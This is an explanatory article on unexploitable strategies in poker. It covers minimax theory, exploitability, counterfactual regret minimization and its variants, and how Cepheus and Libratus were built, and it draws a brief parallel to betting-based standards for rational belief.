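# Unexploitable strategies in poker and game-playing AI, compared with non-exploitability as a standard for belief

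## What makes a poker strategy unexploitable

In game theory, a strategy for a two-player game is unexploitable when no opponent can win more from it on average than the game's rules already allow. Poker is the usual setting. Players bet on private cards and sometimes bluff, so a strategy that looks sound can still lose steadily to anyone who works out its patterns. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have written programs that approximate unexploitable play, and they judge those programs partly by how much a perfect adversary could win from them. Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists have proposed a related test for belief, under which a reasoner's probabilities are acceptable if no bettor from some class can make unlimited money from them.

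Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that finite two-player games with nothing hidden, such as chess, have a solution. John von Neumann's more general theorem of 1928 also covered games with hidden information. According to *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), von Neumann and Émile Borel both wanted a mathematical reason for bluffing.

### Hidden information and strategies

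Unlike chess players, who see the whole position, poker players see only their own cards and the betting, so they have to act without knowing which of many possible positions they are in. Game theorists represent such a game as a tree in which each node is a state of the game, each branch is a deal of the cards or a player's action, and each end point has a payoff. They group the nodes into information sets, each containing all the states a player cannot tell apart when it is their turn to act. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game that researchers use as a toy example, a player who holds the queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the jack or the king. Those two states form one information set, so the player has to use the same strategy in both.

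The groups get large in real games. Bowling and colleagues count about 316 quadrillion states but only about 319 trillion information sets in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player version with fixed bet sizes.

A strategy is a rule that assigns a probability to each legal action at every information set. A pure strategy always takes the same action at a given information set, while a mixed strategy randomises, for example by raising with a certain hand 30 percent of the time and calling otherwise. Most of the theory below depends on the fact that two-player poker without a house fee is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss.

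### A bluffing game worked in full

The smallest example of why a player would randomise comes from the end of a hand. *The Endgame in Poker*, by Ferguson and Ferguson, describes a hand of five-card stud in which one player shows 5-6-7-8 with one card face down, and the opponent shows a pair of kings. If the hidden card is a 4 or a 9, it completes a straight that is certain to win; otherwise the kings win. Only the player with the hidden card knows what it is.

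In a simple example, the pot holds 1 unit, and the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one, with equal probability. The bettor can check or bet 1. After a check, the better hand takes the pot. After a bet, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in 1 more, in which case the better hand takes everything. If we leave out what the bettor put into the pot earlier, betting an unbeatable hand earns 2 if the opponent calls and 1 if the opponent folds. Betting a worthless hand, which is a bluff, earns 1 if the opponent folds and loses 1 if the opponent calls. Checking a worthless hand earns nothing.

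Betting the unbeatable hand never earns less than checking it, so the bettor always bets it. The open question is how often to bluff. Averaged over the two hands, the bettor's winnings under the pure strategies are:

| | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Bettor never bluffs | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bettor always bluffs | 1 | 0.5 |

If the bettor has to pick a row and the opponent finds out which, the opponent holds the bettor to 0.5 by folding to an honest bettor and calling a constant bluffer. If the opponent has to pick a column and the bettor finds out which, the bettor gets 1. With pure strategies, then, the bettor's payoff differs by half the pot depending on which player knows the other's choice.

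Randomising closes the gap. Let the bettor bluff with probability β when holding the worthless hand, and let the opponent call a bet with probability c. The bettor's average winnings are

(1 + c)/2 + β(1 − 2c)/2,

where the first term comes from the unbeatable hand and the second from the bluffs. Set β to 1/2 and c cancels out: the bettor earns 0.75 whatever the opponent does. Set c to 1/2 and β cancels out: the opponent concedes 0.75 however often the bettor bluffs. So the bettor can guarantee 0.75, and the opponent can guarantee that the bettor gets no more.

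Ferguson and Ferguson derive the same solution from what they call the indifference principle, under which each player chooses frequencies so that the other gains nothing by switching between actions. In this game, a bettor who bluffs with half the worthless hands makes one bluff for every two honest bets. An opponent who calls risks 1 to win 2 and is right one time in three, so calling breaks even.

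In their general formulas, for a pot of size s, a bet of size b and a probability P of the unbeatable hand, the opponent should fold with probability b/(s + b), and the bettor should bluff with probability b/(s + b) times P/(1 − P). The opponent's folding probability does not depend on P because it is set to make bluffing unprofitable, and a bluff risks b to win s whatever the value of P. Both formulas hold as long as P stays below (s + b)/(s + 2b), which is 2/3 with these numbers.

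### Value, equilibrium and exploitability

The example contains all the general definitions. A best response is a strategy that earns the most possible against one fixed opposing strategy; against an opponent who always folds, the best response is to bluff every time. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. Bluffing half the worthless hands and calling half the bets form one. The game value is the expected payoff a player can guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game whatever the opponent does, here 0.75 for the bettor. (Subtract the half unit that each player originally put into the pot and the net value is 0.25 for the bettor and −0.25 for the opponent.)

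Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a value. Write u₁(σ₁, σ₂) for player 1's expected payoff when the players use strategies σ₁ and σ₂. Then

v₁ = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy and player 2 chooses the reply that hurts player 1 most. On the right, player 2 commits first. The theorem is that the order makes no difference once players may randomise. In the bluffing game, the two sides were 0.5 and 1 with pure strategies, and both equal 0.75 when the players randomise.

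Exploitability is how much more than its game value a best-responding opponent wins against a strategy. In the notation of Davis (2015), in *Using Response Functions for Strategy Training and Evaluation*, slightly simplified,

exploit(σ₁) = max over σ₂ of u₂(σ₁, σ₂) − v₂ = v₁ − min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂).

It can never be negative, since no strategy guarantees more than the value.

If an opponent in the bluffing game calls with a frequency c below 1/2, the bettor's best response is to bluff every time, which earns 1 − c/2. If c is above 1/2, the best response is never to bluff, which earns (1 + c)/2. Subtracting the game's value of 0.75 from either result gives the caller's exploitability, |c − 1/2|/2. This is zero at c = 1/2 and rises linearly to a quarter of the pot for someone who always calls or always folds, so a caller who is slightly off loses only slightly, even to a perfect adversary.

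In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium strategies are exactly those with zero exploitability. Suppose σ₁ and σ₂ form an equilibrium. Since σ₂ is a best response, player 1's payoff is the least that σ₁ can yield, which is at most v₁. Since σ₁ is also a best response, that payoff is the most that any strategy can get against σ₂, which is at least v₁. The payoff is therefore v₁, and both strategies have zero exploitability. Conversely, suppose σ₁ guarantees player 1 at least v₁ and σ₂ concedes at most v₁. When they meet, the payoff must be v₁, and neither player can improve on it by switching, so they form an equilibrium.

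If a game has several equilibria, a player can choose a strategy from any of them without knowing which the opponent prefers, because each strategy's guarantee holds whatever the opponent does. This argument depends on the game being zero-sum, so that player 2's best response is also the worst response for player 1. That step fails with three players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero.

A player's game value depends on the seat. Bowling and colleagues calculated that the dealer in heads-up limit hold'em can expect to win between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/game. This unit, the usual one in poker research, is thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) won or lost per hand. Players swap seats each hand, so the advantage cancels over time. For the same reason, researchers usually average a program's exploitability over both seats, and Davis points out that they then don't need to know the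 game value.

Johanson (2016) reports in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* that a player who folds every hand has an exploitability of 750 mbb/game, the average of the two forced bets (half a big blind and one big blind). Johanson also gives a common rule of thumb that professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb/game.

### What an unexploitable strategy does not promise

An unexploitable strategy can win less money than an exploitable one. Against an opponent who calls every bet, a bettor who never bluffs earns 1 per hand, while the equilibrium bettor earns 0.75, the same as against any other opponent. But if the opponent catches on and starts folding, the bettor who never bluffs earns only 0.5.

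The program PULPO won the event that ranked entrants by total winnings at the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. Johanson measured its exploitability at 399 mbb/game, almost three times the 135 mbb/game of the least exploitable entrant he tested. PULPO was designed to do better against weak programs, even though this made it more exploitable.

How much an equilibrium strategy wins from a bad player depends on the kind of mistake. In the bluffing game, it gains nothing from an opponent who calls too often or too rarely, because calling and folding do equally well against it. It profits from a bettor who checks unbeatable hands, because betting them would earn the bettor more. A bettor who checks everything makes 0.5 against the equilibrium caller instead of 0.75.

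This distinction helps explain newer experimental results. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) tested an equilibrium strategy for Leduc hold'em, a six-card research game, against a wildly aggressive opponent whose exploitability was 1.26 big blinds per hand. The equilibrium strategy won only 0.018 big blinds per hand. The experimenters had built their opponents by distorting the equilibrium's action frequencies, and only at points where it already mixed between actions. Such errors lose nothing against an equilibrium player, so in theory the result should be near the game value. Unlike these opponents, human beginners also make errors that do lose against an equilibrium player.

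Being unpredictable does not make a strategy unexploitable. A program that flips a coin between calling and raising, whatever its cards, is about as hard to read as a player can be, yet Johanson measured its exploitability in limit hold'em at 2,407 mbb/game. A player who folds every hand is perfectly predictable but loses less than a third as much to a perfect adversary.

Some predictable strategies are optimal. In Ferguson and Ferguson's solution to the bluffing game, when the chance of the unbeatable hand is 2/3 or more, the bettor always bets and the opponent always folds. Each player can predict the other's action, but neither can gain by changing their own. The opponent cannot gain by calling because too few of the bets are bluffs, and the bettor already wins the whole pot. Randomizing helps only when the other player could exploit a fixed action, and only if the actions are mixed in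 the right proportions.

### Why the strategy can be public

The minimax theorem implies that a player can announce an equilibrium strategy in advance without losing anything. The bettor in the example can truthfully tell the opponent, "I bluff with half of my worthless hands," and still win 0.75 on average against the opponent's best reply. A player who announces any other strategy gives up some expected winnings, at most the strategy's exploitability.

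Johanson says that, with seats alternating, an equilibrium strategy at worst breaks even on average, even against an opponent who knows it fully and has unlimited computing power. His research group came close to testing this in public with Cepheus, a program it presented in 2015 that had "essentially solved" heads-up limit hold'em, according to the University of Alberta's *Poker playing program knows when to fold em* (2015). Visitors to a website could look up Cepheus's strategy and play against it. Bowling and colleagues report that visitors played about 3.6 million hands over two years and lost an average of 170 mbb/game, though most quit before finishing a single 100-hand match and few were likely to have been experts.

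The guarantee concerns averages, so an equilibrium player can still lose any particular hand, or a long run of them. It holds even if the opponent knows the strategy's probabilities, but the player's cards and the outcome of each random choice must stay secret. The opponent may know that the player bluffs with half of all worthless hands, but not whether the current hand is a bluff. Ferguson and Ferguson mention players who give their hands away through hesitation or nervousness, and a casino in California where someone spied on the cards through a hole in the ceiling. An opponent with that sort of information is playing a different game from the one the strategy solves, so the original game's value is no longer guaranteed.

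The parallel standard for belief treats probabilities as prices. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 regards 0.70 as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and will buy or sell at that price. A bettor can see the prices, as an opponent can see an announced strategy, and chooses whether to buy or sell each ticket. If the same person also prices "no rain" at 0.4, the bettor can sell them both tickets for 1.10, pay out 1 whether or not it rains, and keep 0.10. Probabilities fail the standard when a bettor can profit from them in this way, and versions of the standard differ over which bettors count and how much they may win.

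## How counterfactual regret minimization computes near-equilibrium play

The bluffing game has only three decisions and can be solved with a few lines of algebra, but heads-up limit hold'em has hundreds of trillions of decisions, far too many to solve by hand. Programs find near-equilibrium strategies for such games by playing against themselves and, after every round, shifting towards the actions that would have done better so far. The standard way to do this is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007).

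### Regret and regret matching

Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always using the best single alternative in hindsight. Suppose that in round t action a would have earned v_t(a) against what the opponent actually did, and that the player's own mix of actions earned u_t on average. After T rounds, the regret for action a is

R_T(a) = sum over t of [v_t(a) − u_t].

The player's regret is the largest of these numbers, and dividing it by T gives the average regret. A no-regret learner is a player whose average regret tends to zero or below against any sequence of opposing play. Such a player can still lose money in every round, as long as no fixed action would have lost much less.

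The statistician James Hannan showed in 1957 that no-regret learners exist. In 1956, David Blackwell had proved a more general theorem about steering a running average of several payoffs into a target region. No-regret learning is the special case in which the payoffs are the regrets for each action and the target is the region where none of them is positive. In 2000 the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell used Blackwell's theorem to justify a simple rule called regret matching, which most poker programs have used in some form. The player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as zero. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses at random.

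Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the rule. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and two regret matchers play each other, both starting with rock. They share the same history, so they always use the same strategy and each earns 0 on average. An action's regret is then the total it would have earned over the rounds so far.

| Round | Both players' strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | What each action would have earned | Regrets after the round |
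|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | −1, 0, 1 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, −0.5, 0.5 | −2, 0.5, 1.5 |
| 5 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 | 0.5, −0.75, 0.25 | −1.5, −0.25, 1.75 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 0 | −0.5, −1.25, 1.75 |
| 7 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.5, −2.25, 1.75 |

Paper would have won round 1, so both players switch to it. Scissors then gains regret until both players play only scissors, and in round 8 they play rock again with probability 0.5/2.25, or about 22 percent.

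Regret matching keeps average regret low whatever the opponent does. The proof uses two lists: r⁺, the regrets with negative entries set to zero, and g, the changes that one round makes to the regrets. The products of their matching entries always sum to zero, because the strategy is proportional to r⁺ and a strategy's average advantage over itself is zero. In round 5 of the table, for example, 0.5 × −0.75 plus 1.5 × 0.25 is 0. The changes are therefore at right angles to r⁺, so by Pythagoras the squared length of r⁺ grows by at most the squared length of g. This is at most |A|Δ² per round, where |A| is the number of actions and Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. After T rounds no regret can exceed Δ√(|A|T), so average regret is at most Δ√|A|/√T.

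### From low regret to low exploitability

Suppose that two players in a zero-sum game have each kept their average regret to at most e. Write σ̄₁ and σ̄₂ for their average strategies and ū for player 1's average payoff, so that player 2's is −ū. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against a series of opposing strategies as it earns against their average. The two regret conditions are therefore

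max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ̄₂) − ū ≤ e

max over σ₂ of u₂(σ̄₁, σ₂) + ū ≤ e.

Adding them removes ū:

max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ̄₂) + max over σ₂ of u₂(σ̄₁, σ₂) ≤ 2e.

The left side is the total that the two players could gain by switching from their average strategies to best responses. Neither gain can be negative, so neither player can gain more than 2e, which makes the average strategies a 2e-equilibrium. The left side is also the sum of the two strategies' exploitabilities, so their average exploitability is at most e. Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025), in *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence*, state the exact version, in which the left side equals the sum of the two players' average regrets.

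This argument also proves von Neumann's minimax theorem without assuming it. Player 1 can guarantee at least what σ̄₁ earns against a best-responding opponent, and player 2 can hold player 1 to what the best reply earns against σ̄₂. By the inequality above, these two amounts differ by at most 2e. Regret matching makes e arbitrarily small with enough play, so the most player 1 can guarantee must equal the least player 2 can hold player 1 to.

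In the rock-paper-scissors example, the average strategy over seven rounds is about 14 percent rock, 39 percent paper and 46 percent scissors. The best reply to it is scissors, which earns 0.25 per round. This equals the largest regret in the last row of the table divided by seven. Both players use pure scissors in round 7, which is a much worse strategy because it loses 1 per round to rock.

The proof covers only the average strategies, and the current strategies can keep cycling. Whenever both players settle on one action, the action that beats it gains regret until they switch to it. The cycles get longer as regrets accumulate, because a single round can change the regrets only by a limited amount. Over many cycles, the time spent on each action evens out. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*, review recent work on this problem. Even improved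 versions of regret matching can cycle while their average strategies converge, although the current strategies do converge in smoothed or slightly perturbed versions.

### Regret at every information set

A poker program could in principle apply regret matching by treating each complete plan for a hand as one action, but there are far too many plans. Leduc hold'em has only 288 information sets, yet Johanson puts the number of deterministic strategies above 10⁸⁶. Zinkevich and colleagues found that a program can instead run a separate regret matcher at every information set, provided each one uses the right measure of value.

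That measure is the counterfactual value. For player i at information set I, when the players use strategies σ, it is

v_i(σ, I) = sum over states h in I of π₋ᵢ(h) × (player i's expected payoff from h onwards).

The weight π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to h. It leaves out the probability of player i's own actions, as if player i had been trying to reach h, which is why the value is called "counterfactual". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that this lets the program keep learning at information sets that the player's current strategy rarely reaches. Otherwise, a player who had stopped making some bet would never find out that it had become profitable.

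On each iteration, the program computes the counterfactual value of every action a at every information set, assuming that the player takes a there and follows the current strategy afterwards. It subtracts the value of the current mix to get the action's regret for that iteration:

r(I, a) = v_i(σ with a played at I, I) − v_i(σ, I).

It adds this to a running total for the action and applies regret matching to the totals to get the next strategy at I.

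The bluffing game, with its pot of 1 and bet of 1, is small enough to work through by hand. Every player starts by choosing each action half the time, so the opponent faces a bet from the unbeatable hand with probability 1/4 and a bluff with probability 1/4. Calling loses 1 against the unbeatable hand and wins 2 against a bluff, so its counterfactual value is 0.25. Folding is worth 0, and the half-and-half mix is worth 0.125. The regrets are 0.125 for calling and −0.125 for folding, so the opponent calls every bet on the second iteration.

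The bettor also learns from the first iteration to bet every unbeatable hand. Bluffing and checking a worthless hand did equally well, so the bettor keeps bluffing half the time. On the second iteration the opponent always calls, so the bettor stops bluffing. On the third, the opponent still calls every bet, but every bet is now an unbeatable hand. That raises the total regret for folding to 0.375, against 0.125 for calling, so on the fourth iteration the opponent calls only a quarter of the time. Bluffing is then profitable again, and the bettor's regret for not bluffing starts to build. The players' strategies circle the equilibrium, which is to bluff with half the worthless hands and call half the bets, while their average strategies converge to it.

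When the program averages the strategies at an information set, it weights each iteration by the probability that the player's own earlier actions would have led there. Suppose a player raised first with some hand on half the iterations and folded it on the other half. The average strategy for play after the raise should include only the iterations in which the player raised. In the bluffing game, no player acts twice, so all the weights are equal.

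### Why the local regrets are enough

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's total regret is at most the sum, over that player's information sets, of the largest positive regret at each. So if every local regret matcher keeps its regret low, the player's total regret is also low, and by the argument above the average strategies approach an equilibrium.

One way to see this is to fix an alternative strategy σ* and switch the player to it one decision at a time, from the start of the hand to the end. Each switch changes the payoff by the local regret for what σ* does at that information set, times the probability that σ* would have reached it. Because σ* is fixed, that probability is the same in every iteration, so the total change at each information set is the total local regret times that probability. The probability is between 0 and 1, so the total change cannot exceed the largest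 positive regret at that information set. This holds for every σ*, including the best one in hindsight.

Putting in the bound for regret matching gives CFR's rate of convergence. With |Iᵢ| information sets for player i and at most |A| actions at each, average regret after T iterations is at most

Δ |Iᵢ| √|A| / √T.

Halving the bound takes four times as many iterations, but in practice CFR does far better than the bound. Zinkevich and colleagues tested it on an abstraction of limit hold'em, a smaller version of the game that merges similar hands, with 1.65 trillion states and about 57 million information sets. After 200 million iterations, when the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average, the measured exploitability within the simplified game was already below 13 mbb/game. After 2 billion iterations, which took less than 14 days on four processors, it was 2.2 mbb/game.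 The general bound for that many iterations still allows a regret more than a thousand times the difference between the best and worst possible results of a hand, though the researchers also derived a much tighter bound specific to poker.

CFR's lower memory use mattered as much as its speed. According to Johanson, linear programming, the earlier standard method, needs memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets, while CFR needs memory that grows in proportion to that number. The 2007 program solved games two orders of magnitude larger than any earlier method could.

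### Sampling

The 2007 experiments could run billions of iterations because each one covered only a small part of the game. The program dealt one set of merged cards per iteration and updated only the 18,496 states that were possible with them. Monte Carlo CFR, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues published in 2009, extends this idea to sampling the players' actions as well. The program scales up the results of unlikely samples so that its estimates of regret are right on average. Each iteration takes much less computation, but the estimates are noisy, so the program needs more iterations. Kim and Sandholm (2026) note in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that Libratus, the program that beat professionals at no-limit poker in 2017, used Monte Carlo CFR, typically spread over 196 computers.

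Johanson's variant of counterfactual regret minimization samples only the public cards and updates the strategy for every private hand that could go with them. This makes each iteration slower but more informative than if it sampled the private cards too.

### CFR+ and its relatives

CFR+, by the independent Finnish programmer Oskari Tammelin, goes back to updating the whole tree on every iteration and makes three changes. The first, called regret matching+, resets any negative total regret to zero after each update. Under ordinary regret matching, an action that has done badly for a long time builds up negative regret, which later gains must cancel before the player tries the action again. In the table above, rock's regret falls to −2 and the players do not return to rock until round 8. If they start the same way with regret matching+, they return to it in round 5.

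The second change gives iteration t a weight of t in the average, so that the weaker early strategies count for less. The third updates the players in turn, so that player 2 responds to player 1's latest strategy. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports that the best known bound for CFR+ is twice as bad as the one for CFR, but that CFR+ typically converges much faster.

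The original proof that CFR+ works fails when the players update in turn. The argument above adds up two regrets from the same rounds, but with alternating updates the players' records no longer match. In *Revisiting CFR+ and Alternating Updates*, Burch, Moravcik and Schmid (2018) reproduce a counterexample found by Gabriele Farina and colleagues. Two players repeatedly choose 0 or 1, and the first wins 1 from the second if both choose 1. Both alternate between 0 and 1, making the same choice each round. The first player's record pairs each choice with the second player's matching choice, while the second player's record pairs each choice with the first player's next choice, which is always different. Neither record shows any regret. Yet both average strategies are 50-50, and each player could gain 0.25 per round by switching to a fixed choice.

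Burch and colleagues repaired the proof by adding a term for how much player 1 gains or loses with each change of strategy. In the counterexample, player 1 sometimes switches to a worse choice. Regret matching and regret matching+ never switch to a strategy that does worse against the opposing strategy they have just updated on, so the original bound holds for them.

The large benefit of alternating updates is still only partly explained. When Li and Huang compared the two schedules on 47 small games, the error after 20,000 iterations was about 41 times as large with simultaneous updates as with alternating ones in the median game. The ratio was 119 in Kuhn poker and 321 in Leduc hold'em. A popular explanation is that seeing the opponent's newest strategy works like a good forecast of the next one. To test this, Li and Huang gave a forecasting version of the algorithm the same fresh information,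 but let it affect only the next choice, not the stored regrets. This version's error was typically 33 times that of the alternating version. Fresh information seems to help mainly when it is stored in the regrets.

Brown and Sandholm's discounted CFR gradually reduces the weight of past regrets. In the version they recommend, the program halves negative regrets after each iteration t and multiplies positive ones by t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1), which soon approaches 1. Early mistakes therefore matter less over time, and the program can retry an action that once looked terrible fairly soon. In predictive variants, the program also adds an estimate of the next iteration's regrets before choosing a strategy, usually assuming that they will resemble the last iteration's.

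### Advances in 2025 and 2026

Zhang and colleagues developed a version of regret matching that combines a strong theoretical guarantee with speed in practice. Other algorithms had long been guaranteed to reduce error in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of iterations. Variants of regret matching had a weaker guarantee of 1/√T but were usually faster in actual games. Cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many iterations at the first rate and a hundred times as many at the second. Predictive regret matching+ can converge at the slower rate even in a game with three actions per player. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to moments when the stored regrets shrink, which makes the player's strategy jump around and become hard for the opponent to predict. Their version never lets the overall size of the stored regrets fall. It has the 1/T guarantee, and in their benchmark games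 it was about as fast as predictive regret matching+ or faster.

Language models have also begun to design variants of CFR. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system to repeatedly rewrite the code for CFR+'s update rules, keeping the versions with the lowest exploitability on four small games. The resulting algorithm had the lowest exploitability of all the variants tested on 15 of 18 games, including the four it had trained on. The feature that mattered most on the other games was leaving the first 500 iterations out of the average. Every test ran for exactly 1,000 iterations, so that cutoff may work less well in longer runs. A version reduced to the algorithm's three main ideas did worse on the training games but slightly better on the rest, so some of the complexity was probably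 overfitting.

Other work speeds up each iteration. Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as a series of matrix operations, which graphics processors handle well, and measured speedups of up to about 18,900 times over the Python code in OpenSpiel, a standard research library, and 3,400 times over its C++ code. Those baselines may be weak, since Li and Huang say in *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) that the best programs running on a single processor thread are much faster than Kim and Sandholm's. On a part of no-limit hold'em with over a billion states, Li and Huang's own system ran an iteration in about 50 milliseconds on a desktop machine. That is fast enough to run hundreds of iterations in the few seconds a program has to make a decision.

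### Cepheus and the solution of limit hold'em

Cepheus, the program whose strategy visitors could look up online, is still the clearest demonstration of the method. Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to compute its strategy for all of heads-up limit hold'em. They merged only strategically equivalent hands (the suits are interchangeable before the flop, for example), which reduced the 319 trillion information sets to about 13.8 trillion. The largest poker game anyone had solved before was hundreds of times smaller.

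Storing a regret and an average probability for every action would have taken 262 terabytes, even at low numerical precision. Tammelin devised a compression scheme that shrank the data by a factor of about 13, and the team also dropped the average strategy, as explained below. That left 10.9 terabytes, which they spread over the hard disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. One computer handled the first two rounds of betting, and the other 199 shared the 110,565 subgames that follow. Each iteration took about an hour, and the full run of 1,579 iterations took 68.5 days and 900 core-years of processor time.

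The final strategy's exploitability was 0.986 mbb/game. Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially solved" because a lifetime of play would not be enough to reliably distinguish this from zero. They imagined a person playing the best possible response to Cepheus for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Because the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, Cepheus would have to be exploitable for about 1.05 mbb/game for this player to have a 95 percent chance of finishing ahead. The team rounded this down to a threshold of 1 mbb/game.

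This claim is weaker than it may sound. At 0.986 mbb/game, the perfect adversary's expected profit over that 70-year lifetime is about 60,000 big blinds, and the standard deviation of the total is about 39,000. The adversary would finish ahead roughly 94 times out of 100, leaving Cepheus a small chance of coming out ahead by luck. The team calculated Cepheus's remaining error directly from its strategy, using a method described in a later section. The error hardly matters against human opponents, because the 50 mbb/game that professionals hope to win is about fifty times larger.

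The proof covers average strategies, but the Cepheus team used the strategy from the last iteration. They had noticed that in CFR+ the current strategy's exploitability also regularly fell towards zero, and when they measured both, the average was more exploitable. No theorem guaranteed this, and regret matching+ can cycle in other games. Measuring exploitability directly establishes the quality of Cepheus's strategy, regardless of how the team found it.

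The solution settled some arguments among players. When Cepheus acts first in a hand, it calls instead of raising only 0.06 percent of the time, which agrees with conventional wisdom. As the non-dealer, it plays more hands than most people do. Other equilibria might differ on these points, so people who play differently from Cepheus are not necessarily making a mistake.

### What the guarantee needs

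The proof that CFR approaches an equilibrium requires two players and payoffs that sum to zero. Otherwise, ū does not cancel when we add the regrets. With more players or other payoffs, no-regret play still leads to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint distribution of play from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. Reaching such an equilibrium generally does not make any player's strategy unexploitable.

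The step from local regrets to total regret also needs perfect recall, which means players never forget what they have seen or done. If a player could reach the same information set by different actions of their own, the probability of reaching it under σ* would vary from state to state, and the program could not factor it out of the local regret. Johanson reports that his group often ran CFR on simplified games where players forget earlier details, with excellent results but no guarantee.

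Finally, the program needs a complete specification of the rules to compute counterfactual values, including every legal action, every payoff and the probability of every deal. Poker players agree on these in advance, so the guarantee for the modeled game also applies to the game they actually play. If a payoff or probability is wrong, CFR still converges, but to an equilibrium of the wrong game, and the error can't be detected from its regrets.

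## How Libratus played a game too large to solve

The Cepheus team's computers went through all of limit hold'em 1,579 times to solve it. Even one pass through no-limit hold'em is impossible. In the version that researchers use, each player starts every hand with 20,000 chips, the big blind is 100 chips, and a bet can be almost any whole number of chips, so the two-player game has about 10^161 decision points. Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, beat four specialists in 2017. It solved a simplified version of the game in advance, then solved parts of the real game in more detail as it reached them.

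### Shrinking the game

Card abstraction puts similar hands into one bucket and treats them identically. For example, a king-high flush and a queen-high flush are usually worth about the same. Bet abstraction limits the model to a few bet sizes. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that a $101 bet hardly differs from a $100 bet, so a program can leave it out of the model and treat it as $100 if an opponent makes it. Researchers call this rounding "action translation."

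Many programs choose buckets by grouping hands with similar chances of winning at the end, which misses some strategic differences. For example, if the board shows three hearts, the ace of hearts with a worthless second card is a weak hand but a good one for bluffing, because the opponent cannot have the best flush. Li and Huang (2026), in *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, run as few as ten iterations of CFR on the unabstracted game and group hands by their estimated values at each decision. The strategy is still poor after ten iterations, but the ranking of the hands is already almost right. In a variant of hold'em with two boards and 200 buckets, this method cut exploitability by at least 80 percent compared with grouping by chance of winning. In the last round of ordinary hold'em, the reduction was at most 27 percent,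 and in one setting exploitability rose slightly.

### When a finer abstraction does worse

An equilibrium of the abstract game guarantees nothing against an opponent who can do things that the abstraction leaves out. A finer abstraction can even produce a more exploitable strategy. Researchers used to assume the opposite, and in the early poker competitions the team that solved the largest abstraction usually won. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) reported exceptions in Leduc hold'em, which is small enough to measure exploitability exactly. When neither player could tell a jack from a queen in the first round, the resulting strategy was exploitable for 272.2 thousandths of a bet per hand. When both could tell all the cards apart, the figure rose to 359.9. In a no-limit version, the figure was 238.0 when the only bet allowed in the abstraction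 was all-in, and 373.3 when both players could also bet the size of the pot.

Their smallest example is a table of payoffs from the column player to the row player:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If the row player chooses B with probability p, the expected payoffs against columns a, b, c and d are 7, 2 + 8p, 8 − 3p and 6p. The best choice in the full game is p = 8/9, which guarantees 5.33. If columns c and d are left out, any p of at least 5/8 is an equilibrium strategy, and even the worst of these guarantees 3.75 in the full game. Adding c back leaves only one equilibrium strategy, p = 6/11, which guarantees 3.27 in the full game. Column c gives the row player a reason to choose A more often, but the smaller game still lacks column d, against which A yields 0.

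Giving the row player more options in the model can also lead to a worse strategy in the full game. If the model contains only B and c, the row player chooses B, which guarantees 5 in the full game. If the model also includes A, the row player switches to it, expecting 8. This strategy exploits the column player's lack of d in the model, but in the full game the column player can play d and hold the row player to 0.

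Solving an abstraction more exactly can also make the resulting strategy more exploitable in the real game. In *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012) ran CFR on an abstraction of limit hold'em with 57 million information sets. The strategy's exploitability within the abstraction kept falling, but its exploitability in the real game fell to 277 mbb/game and then rose to 305.

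### CFR-BR

Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's abstraction never makes the solution more exploitable if the opponent in the model can play the full game. The solution is then the least exploitable strategy that the player's abstraction allows, and a finer abstraction only adds strategies to choose from. But running CFR for an unabstracted opponent in limit hold'em would have taken 140 terabytes of memory.

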